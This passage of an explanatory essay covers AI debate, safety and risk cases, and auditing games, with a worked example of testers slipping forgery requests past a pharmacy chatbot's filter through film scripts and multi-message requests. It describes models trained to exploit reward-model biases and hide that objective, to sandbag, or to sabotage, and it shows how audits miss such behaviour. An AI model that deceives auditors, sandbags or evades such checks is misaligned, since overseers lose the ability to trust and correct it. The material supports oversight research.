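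The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. The winner might get 1 point and the loser -1. If one model defends the true answer and the judge picks it with probability p, that model's expected score is p × 1 + (1 - p) × (-1), or 2p - 1. A judge who is right 70% of the time gives the honest model an average of 0.4 points and the dishonest one -0.4. Developers can use these points as a reward in training, which would teach the models to be honest. With a judge who is right only 45% of the time, the honest model averages -0.1, and training would reward dishonesty. The proposal therefore relies on false answers being easier to expose than to defend, at least in front of the judge being used.

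Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns it the wrong answer half the time. Several experiments up to 2024 found that judges did better with debate, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). When people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues, who published one of those experiments in 2024, also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so made more mistakes.

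Consultancy may be too easy to beat, however, because a real adviser isn't normally told to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* cites criticism of using the standard version as a benchmark, and describes an alternative called open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. It also reports that Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate case for each side, to be the strongest of their comparisons. If double consultancy does nearly as well as debate, most of the benefit comes from hearing both sides and little from letting them answer each other.

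Two studies found that debate improved human judges' accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate, but the debate judges started slightly ahead, so the gain relative to consultancy was closer to 8 points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Its experiments took account of what the judges believed beforehand, because a useless debate can look effective if the judge already knows the answer.

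In the same 2026 experiments, debate produced no comparable gains in most settings when weaker AI models were the judges, and some of these models became less accurate. This matters because much of the appeal of AI debate is that a model could judge thousands of debates cheaply.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, as its title indicates. The paper compares how well a weaker judge grades a stronger model's answers after a debate, after a consultancy and with the answer alone. It also cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Debate could therefore help because a strong model might point out errors that a weaker judge would miss.

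The same paper describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. For a given skill gap between the overseer and the system being overseen, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the gap grew. AI debate may therefore be least reliable for the most capable systems, even though it was meant for overseeing them.

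In an argument about a safeguard, AI debaters could read thousands of test transcripts and point a human judge to the few that matter. They wouldn't make the process independent, though. If the developer supplies both debaters, they may fail to recognise the same flaws, and neither would raise them with the judge.

### One safeguard argued both ways

Debate and structured controversy are easier to tell apart when the same people argue about the same evidence. Suppose the company behind the pharmacy assistant has repaired its filter. Its engineers want to release the product, but a team of outside testers has doubts, and the two groups have to settle whether the filter is adequate.

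The engineers made 400 attempts to get help with forgery, 20 in each of 20 forms of writing, and only 8 succeeded, so the filter's failure rate was 2%. The engineers don't publicize that all 8 were film scripts, which means the filter missed 40% of the 20 film scripts.

The outsiders spread their requests over several messages, each harmless by itself. They succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts, or 15%. They don't emphasize that 5 of the 9 answers describe forgeries any pharmacist would spot, which leaves 4 that would help a forger.

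In the debate, the engineers open with their 2% figure and the outsiders with their 15%. Under cross-examination, the engineers admit they never tried spreading a request over several messages, and the outsiders admit each of their attempts took about 40 minutes. In the rebuttals, the engineers argue that no ordinary customer would go to such trouble, and the outsiders reply that forgers aren't ordinary customers. The judge finds for the outsiders because the engineers had no answer to an attack they hadn't tested.

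The verdict is sensible, but nobody has mentioned film scripts. The outsiders didn't know to ask about them, and the engineers had no reason to bring them up. For the same reason, the judge still thinks all nine of the outsiders' successes were dangerous.

In the structured controversy, the first three steps produce much the same arguments. Then the teams swap sides. The outsiders have to make the best case for the filter, so they ask for the engineers' full results and find the film scripts. The engineers have to make the best case against it, so they read all nine transcripts with a pharmacist, who tells them that five are useless. The teams then write their joint conclusion.

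| | After the debate | After the structured controversy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the filter adequate? | No, according to the judge | Yes for single requests, once it stops film scripts; not yet for requests spread over several messages |
| Film scripts | Nobody mentioned them | 8 of 20 got through |
| Requests spread over several messages | 9 of 60 got through | 9 of 60 got through, and 4 would help a forger |
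| What happens next | The engineers choose a repair | The filter will check whole conversations, and testers will make 60 new attempts |
| Still in dispute | Whether forgers would spend 40 minutes on an attack | How many useful answers would be too many |

The example favours structured controversy because each team was withholding something that the swap exposed. A less cooperative developer might give the outsiders only a summary when they asked for the full results, and the swap would then achieve very little. An experienced debater might also have asked for the results in writing during cross-examination.

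The joint conclusion has drawbacks too. Four tired people near the end of a long meeting may agree on "a small number of useful answers" because nobody wants to argue about the number. The outsiders also become partly responsible for the repair, like the tester who helped fix the assistant's original flaw, so someone else should make the 60 new attempts. Even 60 failures in a row wouldn't quite rule out a success rate of 5%.

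Both teams could guard against a compromise that the evidence doesn't support by writing down their verdicts before the first step and publishing them with the joint conclusion. If the outsiders moved from "unsafe" to "safe after two repairs", readers could then ask which evidence changed their minds. If there was no new evidence, readers would have good reason to suspect that the outsiders had given in.

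## Safety cases, risk cases and trial procedure

The two teams that argued about the pharmacy assistant's filter can write a joint conclusion, but someone still has to decide whether to release the product. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a company seeking approval presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have started to use safety cases too. Critics of the method think that people who write safety cases look mainly for evidence that they are right, and one proposed remedy is to have a second team argue that the system is not safe enough, as in a trial.

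### A safety case for one filter

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective (the main claim it has to establish), arguments, evidence and a scope. The developer writes the safety case and gives it to whoever makes the decision. A very short one for the pharmacy assistant's repaired filter might look like this.

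| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Customers won't get useful help with forging a prescription |
| Scope | The text chat, in its current version, for six months |
| Argument | If customers could get past the filter, skilled testers could too. Skilled testers tried and failed. Nothing will weaken the filter during the six months. |
| Evidence | 60 failed attacks, a record of the methods used, and a plan to retest after any update |

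Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for supporting a claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Sixty failed attacks are evidence about customers only if the testers are at least as good as customers at getting past the filter, so a safety case that cites those attacks also needs to argue that the testers are that good.

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim if nobody answered it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses two problems that would be defeaters here.

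The first is that the testers may be weaker than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect every red team to miss something, so a developer has to work out who the attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they are. The pharmacy testers spent about 40 minutes on each attempt. A forger who sells prescriptions for a living could spend a month, or write a program that sends thousands of variations. The company could respond by hiring testers who know the trade and giving them more time.

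The second is that customers as a group may make many more attempts than a few testers. Suppose one attack in 200 succeeds. There would then be about a 74% chance that 60 attempts all fail, but 10,000 attempts by customers would produce about 50 successes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the testers would need about 600 attempts, or 400 hours at their current pace. The company might prefer to make a weaker claim, for example that the filter stops most attempts and staff will notice the rest, and then provide evidence about the staff.

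Red teams matter most for two of the four kinds of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. One is the inability argument, that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. The other is the control argument, that it couldn't get past the restrictions on it. Both depend on a red team having found the best available attacks. The remaining two arguments are that the system can be trusted to behave well and that a trustworthy AI adviser has vouched for it.

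### The charge that authors look for good news

The most famous bad safety case was for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official review, published in 2009. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He thought the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

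*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base took part, and few people there knew that the safety case existed. It left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also complained that people writing military safety cases argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and he called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies".

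Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose papers include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), has made the charge more generally. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her argument that safety case authors suffer from confirmation bias and seek out evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. An engineer who believes the pharmacy filter works will naturally think of tests it should pass. Clymer and colleagues cite her further point that reviewers may miss a threat the author has left out.

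Some specialists in safety cases accept much of this. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk.

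Others are less worried. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why civil aviation's designated engineering representatives don't suffer badly from the same bias. The US regulator authorises these engineers, some of whom work for manufacturers, to approve technical data. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised the regulator for delegating too much to Boeing. Even so, civil aviation's long safety record suggests that people can do this work well from inside a company, at least in an industry with decades of accident investigations to learn from.

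The Nimrod disaster also provides only limited support for bringing in outsiders. Haddon-Cave blamed outside consultants for writing military safety cases about equipment they may never have seen, and he wanted the people who operated and maintained that equipment to have a major role. He still called safety cases "invaluable tools" when used properly.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are making a related mistake by concentrating on testing finished models. They point out that aircraft are safe because of the decisions engineers make throughout the design, not because test flights don't crash. An author who starts writing after the model is ready also has a product to defend, which can only make confirmation bias worse.

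### A second team that argues the opposite

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind everyone that their purpose was to manage risk. There would still be one document, and the armed services and their regulator would write it themselves.

Clymer and colleagues use the term "risk case" differently, to mean a structured argument that a system is not safe enough. They recommend that a competent group of third-party experts write one and that regulators review it alongside the developer's safety case, which would put advanced AI systems "on trial". Ideally, the two sides would exchange several rounds of arguments and meet in person. Evaluators would decide based on both cases. The paper suggests as a model the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts discuss evidence, much of it in public, and then vote.

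Clymer and colleagues say an evaluator could be a regulator or an industry committee, but they don't specify that evaluators must be neutral. An industry committee could include companies that sell similar models, and those companies have an interest in how strict the standard is. Anyone who wants a neutral decision-maker would have to add rules about who can serve.

The risk case for the pharmacy assistant might be that a determined forger will get useful help within six months. The outside testers would point out that nobody has yet tried an automated attack. The engineers would then have to address a doubt they might not have raised themselves.

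Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This history is a weak argument against the proposal, because Clymer and colleagues want both documents. A bigger problem is that Clymer and colleagues devote only a few paragraphs to the idea and support it with analogies rather than a test of whether a risk case leads to better decisions.

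### How OpenAI assigns the roles

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply during training, so developers would at least start the documentation before the model is finished.

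卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes who does what.

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Author | The team behind the training run, whose senior leaders answer for the safety case |
| Opponent | Another team member, who writes a dissent report looking for holes and giving a separate estimate of the risk |
| Reply | The training team, which has to respond to the dissent |
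| Decision-makers | The research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto |
| Oversight | Internal bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, and auditors with enough access to check the case |

The individual vetoes favour caution because every reviewer must agree to a run. This goes further than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that research leaders are accountable for the safety case and are also among those who can veto it. This overlap is less of a concern because a veto can only stop a run.

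The guidelines still leave every vote with the company's senior managers. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management has all the power. The opponent is also an insider, whereas Clymer and colleagues want outsiders to write the risk case.

A formal dissent report should at least be harder to ignore than an email. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees told executives the company wasn't adequately monitoring new models during testing, and the executives disregarded them to meet release deadlines.

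But the person who writes the report also has to keep working there. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The company replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the public statements, but an employee asked to write a harsh dissent may worry whichever side is right.

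By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. It adds that the internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, which does not commit the group to doing so.

### The parts of a trial

Courts have rules for several problems that also arise in disputes over AI tests. The first is who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof, so the defendant goes free if the evidence is too weak. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, so weak evidence should mean no release. An uninvited tester usually has the burden herself, because the product stays on sale unless she can show that something is wrong with it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας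 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They left open how to enforce this.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. In English and American courts, a civil claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Clymer and colleagues want the standard for AI to depend on the harm, as it does in aviation, where regulators use a grid with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. Showing that a system is more likely safe than not might be enough for a film guide that sometimes reveals spoilers, but not for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. For a catastrophe, Clymer and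 colleagues give a probability of 0.1% over the period of use as an example of an acceptable limit.

Disclosure rules determine what each side must show the other. American prosecutors must give the defence important evidence that favours the accused, and the parties in a civil case can demand documents from each other. A similar duty would have forced the pharmacy engineers to reveal that film scripts got past their filter. Each side must also be able to check what it receives. OpenAI wants capability thresholds to rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that the company's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

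OpenAI's dissent report, which requires a reply, is like a single round of written cross-examination. Those replying have time to prepare a careful answer that avoids the point, whereas a questioner in the room can ask again if an answer is evasive. She might ask how long the testers had, what they weren't allowed to try and whether anyone left out a failed test.

The testers resemble expert witnesses, who explain specialised evidence to a court and leave the decision to others. Each side often hires its own experts, although a court can also appoint one.

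Whoever judges a safety case has to understand the argument well enough to reject it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests questions for testing this. Which claims could you remove from the safety case without changing your decision? How would your decision change if people used the system more widely than the case allows? If the decision proves unsafe in six months, what might you have misjudged? What would you do if you learned that the technical team hadn't understood a risk you had accepted on its word? A decision-maker who can't answer has probably trusted the people who wrote the case instead of judging it.

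### What a failed attack proves

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case consists of failed attacks. How much they prove depends on how likely the red team was to find a flaw if there was one.

If 100 of 200 AI systems have a serious flaw, a red team that finds such a flaw 90% of the time will find 90 and miss 10. It will also find nothing in the 100 sound systems. Of the 110 systems where it finds nothing, 10 have a flaw, so a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 9%. A red team that finds a flaw only 20% of the time will miss 80 of the 100 flaws. It will find nothing in 180 systems, 80 of which have a flaw, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 44%.

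If p is the probability of a flaw before the test and d is the red team's chance of finding it if it exists, the probability of a flaw after the red team finds nothing is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a clean result from the 90% team | After a clean result from the 20% team |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 80% | 29% | 76% |

A strict standard of proof requires an extremely good red team. If the probability of a flaw starts at 50%, a clean result lowers it below 1% only if the team had about a 99% chance of finding a flaw that was there. Ten weak teams could do roughly as well as one strong one. If each had a 20% chance and they searched independently, ten clean results would lower the probability from 50% to about 10%. If all ten tried the same attacks, the last nine results would add almost nothing.

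A red team's report does not show its detection rate, the share of a system's flaws that the team finds. The developer will tend to assume the rate is near 90%, and whoever writes the risk case will tend to assume it is near 20%, so the two sides could agree about every attack and still disagree about whether to release the system. Questions about the team's time, access and skill are useful in cross-examination because these affect the rate. Someone could also estimate the rate by planting flaws in a system and counting how many the team finds, although a team that is good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding natural ones.

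*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method for quantifying confidence in a safety argument would give trustworthy results in practice. Advocates of a method usually support it with one example in which the answer looks plausible. The calculation above is open to the same criticism, and it is more useful for showing which assumption people disagree about than for deciding whether a system meets a 1% limit.

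### Opposing parties or one investigator

Clymer and colleagues' proposal follows the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, in which opposing parties choose and present most of the evidence. In inquisitorial procedure, more common in continental Europe, the court directs the investigation and a judge asks most of the questions. Many legal systems mix the two.

Some AI arrangements are closer to inquisitorial procedure. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute choose their own attacks and reach their own conclusions, although they can't block a release. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will examine four claims about OpenAI's models from inside the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes the possibility of a regulator that both reviews a safety case and decides on it, which would come closest to an inquisitorial judge. OpenAI's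 dissent report adds a small adversary step to a process in which the company otherwise investigates itself.

*Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker, collects the best-known experiments comparing the procedures. In one, participants judged a man who had injured someone in a fight and claimed self-defence. The experimenters had first led some of them to expect guilt by showing them similar cases. Everyone then received the same evidence, either from two opposing presenters or from a single one. The expectation had less influence on people who heard opposing presenters. This is encouraging for risk cases, because an evaluator who has read a long safety case may also expect a particular answer.

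In another of the experiments, law students investigated a dispute by buying facts. Some represented one side and others worked for the court. When the first facts looked bad for a client, the student representing that client searched harder than students working for the court. A risk-case team might likewise keep looking after a neutral investigator had stopped. But the extra searching made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was, so a judge could mistake a clear case for a close one.

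Thibaut and Walker also found that participants considered adversary procedure fairer, even when they lost. A developer might accept an unfavourable decision more readily after such a hearing, but a procedure can feel fair and still produce the wrong answer. The experiments were simplified, and a single student working for the court is a poor substitute for a trained investigating judge. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker concluded that adversary procedure suits conflicts of interest, while disputes about facts, such as scientific ones, need a procedure controlled by a neutral decision-maker.

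Hired experts are a particular weakness of adversary procedure. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders with two standard risk-assessment instruments.

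Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference varied by offender and instrument, and the largest was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average "prosecution" expert in that comparison gave the offender a higher risk score than about 80% of the "defence" experts. The difference was larger on the instrument that required more personal judgement than on the one based mainly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

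The experts had all read the same files, so the difference didn't come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts or hiding evidence. Those practices could make the difference larger in real cases. Every expert thought they were working for one side, so the experiment can't show how far either group's scores were from those a neutral expert would have given.

The result suggests that a pharmacist hired by the developer and one hired by the risk-case team could honestly disagree about whether the same answer would help a forger. The evaluators could reduce this problem by choosing the pharmacist themselves, agreeing on scoring rules beforehand and not telling the pharmacist which side submitted each transcript.

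### Advocacy and unequal money

Critics of adversary procedure can use this evidence to argue that opposing roles reward advocacy over truth. They can also argue that the procedure favours the richer side, which in AI is nearly always the developer. The developer has the model itself and more engineers and computers than any outside team, and it can keep answering objections until its opponents run out of money.

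Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Funding wouldn't give these organisations access to the model, and the funder may influence what they write, as with auditors. An inquisitorial system also depends on funding, because an investigator with a small budget will rely heavily on the developer's documents.

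Money and skilled advocacy distort the outcome less when the parties argue only about questions that testing can't settle. A tester appointed by the evaluators could measure how often attacks on the pharmacy filter succeed, and a pharmacist could judge which answers are useful without knowing which side submitted them. The engineers and the outside testers would then argue about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, where persuasive skill is hard to keep out anyway. The engineers would first have to hand over all their test records. If they refused, the evaluators could withhold approval, because the burden of proof is on the company.

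## Anthropic's blind auditing experiment

Developers can test how reliable a red team's clean results are by planting a flaw and seeing whether the team finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a flaw in a model and asked four teams to find it. Anthropic called this a blind auditing game because the teams didn't know what the flaw was.

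### How Anthropic planted the flaw

When developers train a chatbot, they often use a second program called a reward model to score its answers in place of human raters. A chatbot can learn to raise its score even when that makes its answers worse for the user. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to do this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model 52 fictional biases that a reward model might have, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. Because the biases were invented, an auditor who saw an odd recipe couldn't look up the cause.

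In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) outline the model's three stages of training, which they followed to make a public copy. In the first stage, the model learned from made-up documents describing the biases. In the second, the researchers trained it to act on those biases. In the third, they trained it not to reveal its objective under questioning.

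The organisers also had to show that the model had learned the flaw, because otherwise a team that found nothing might have been right. Marks and colleagues left a few biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had not been trained to exploit them. It would act on these biases only if it had learned to please the scorer, rather than just a list of habits. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the check with five biases and 100 prompts for each, and their copy of the model exploited the biases it hadn't practised. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well, so a model can fail this check, which makes a pass more informative.

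### Four teams, three successes

Three of the teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions through an API, failed despite a lot of effort. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take "a few days".

VentureBeat doesn't name the auditors' employers. United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* calls the teams "independent", but this may only mean that they worked separately. Either way, they weren't third parties in Longpre's strict sense, because Anthropic ran the experiment and decided what each team could see.

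The university's summary also says that some auditors succeeded by using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. These pointed to concepts connected with reward models, which helped the auditors find the made-up documents in the training data. In some cases, searching the data by meaning worked just as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that success depended heavily on the samples of training data.

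That dependence makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. The data contained a description of the flaw because Anthropic had written one to plant it. The pharmacy assistant's training data is unlikely to include a document stating that the assistant helps novelists forge prescriptions. Auditors looking for a flaw that nobody planted might still find the data useful, but they would have to work out much more themselves.

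### What the fourth team's failure supports

The fourth team's failure fits the view that questioning a model isn't enough to find an objective it has learned to hide. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which tests a new auditing method on the public copy, also supports this view, reporting a 0% detection rate for standard techniques. However, the copy is a severe test because its makers trained it to resist that kind of questioning.

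One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail for some other reason, such as a wrong guess on the first day, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. If three teams had more access and three had less, and only the three with more access succeeded, the corresponding chance would be one in 20.

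The experiment also can't show which kind of access mattered, since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. This matters to outside evaluators negotiating access, because a developer might let them search its training data on its own computers but refuse to hand over the weights, or the reverse. Separating the two effects would take more teams, some with only the weights and some with only the data.

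### Measuring the testers

A red team that reports 15 flaws in an ordinary exercise may have found most of the model's flaws or only a few. When the organisers plant a flaw, they know what the team should find, so they can score the team as well as the model. Three of the four teams succeeded, which would suggest a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also had different access, so the 75% figure combines results from two kinds of audit.

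Every team in Anthropic's game examined the same flawed model, so the game tested whether auditors could find a flaw but not whether they would raise a false alarm. A good test of auditors also includes sound models, as did the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which was run by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities (sandbagging). The other three were sound, although two of them had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the answers.

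In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their internal activity. It identified one of the two flawed models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. It wrote that the flawed model it missed was the only one fit for release.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It caught the model it had missed and cleared one of the sound ones, but lost confidence in its one correct answer from the first phase. It finished with two correct answers out of five, the same number it would have got by flagging every model.

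Deeper access therefore helped with some models but didn't produce a reliable audit, partly because time was limited. Later analysis suggested that the blue team could probably have caught the second flawed model if it had run the same kind of training test on it. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team is too few to estimate a detection rate, and this also applies to Anthropic's fourth team.

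### Why the opponents had a common purpose

In both games, the red team that prepared the models tried to beat the auditors who examined them. This did little damage to cooperation, because the red team was always going to reveal its secret at the end, when the auditors would learn what had fooled them. The engineers in the debate about the pharmacy filter, by contrast, had a reason never to mention film scripts. After Taylor and colleagues' game, the two teams worked together on methods that might have caught the flawed models. Sheshadri and colleagues write that methods from Anthropic's game informed the company's later audits of real products.

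The stakes were also low, since no launch depended on either result. That would change if developers did as Marks suggested to VentureBeat and gave a new model to people with a proven record of finding hidden goals. If they found none, he said, that would provide "some assurance". Scores in auditing games would be a sensible way to establish such a record. But once contracts depended on the scores, auditors would have a reason to practise on the kinds of flaw that organisers tend to plant.

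### AI auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can start afresh as often as researchers like. A single agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fix on its first idea. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Even four agents with independent 13% chances would produce at least one success about 43% of the time, so the pooled agents probably shared many of their mistakes, or the pooling lost some correct answers.

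Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigating agent on the same game, which may have inflated the results.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the experiment from one flawed model to 56. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. At the end of each audit, the agent could make ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

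| What the agent could use | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The summaries came from Petri, an auditing program that Anthropic has released publicly. They improved the agent's results on some behaviours. With them, the agent spotted a model that gives in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 with chat alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Ren and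 colleagues' evidence that knowing about earlier work may narrow a red team's search came only from interviews. These figures are firmer evidence, though they come from AI agents and not people.

The honesty tool also did harm because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

The *AuditBench* results also complicate the case for giving outsiders a model's weights. The best tool needed only the model's outputs. On models trained less strongly against confessing, tools that use a model's internals helped with one method of planting the hidden behavior and made little difference with the other. On models trained more strongly, agents did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone.

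*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Agents had to predict how a model's behaviour would change when researchers edited the prompt, and those with tools for reading the model's internals did no better than those that only read the transcript.

These results don't weaken the case for access to training data, because *AuditBench* didn't offer its agent any. Anthropic's own agents won the original game by relying on both data search and interpretability tools, which read a model's internals and could lead an auditor to the right documents. Access to weights also lets auditors train a model, and Taylor and colleagues' blue team caught one model only after being allowed to train it. A developer deciding what to offer outsiders should therefore ask what they will do with each kind of access and whether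 they have the time and skill to do it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) came closer to everyday practice by testing a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by coin toss.

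The program alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but it left out the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A developer that relies on automated audits could therefore approve a model despite having evidence of sabotage in its files. The result is encouraging for audits by experienced insiders who know the tools, but a newcomer from outside might do worse. Anthropic also set the test for its own audit, and Bowman co-wrote the report.

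### Planted flaws and natural ones

These games measure how well people find artificial flaws, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this limitation for *AuditBench*, because the narrow training they used can leave clear traces inside a model. Auditors in a game may also search harder because they expect to find something, whereas a red team examining a real product may decide after two days without finding a flaw that none exists.

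Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the people who planted them often trained the model to conceal them. Many natural flaws appear once someone tries the right request. For example, nobody had trained the pharmacy assistant to hide that it would describe forgery in a novel.

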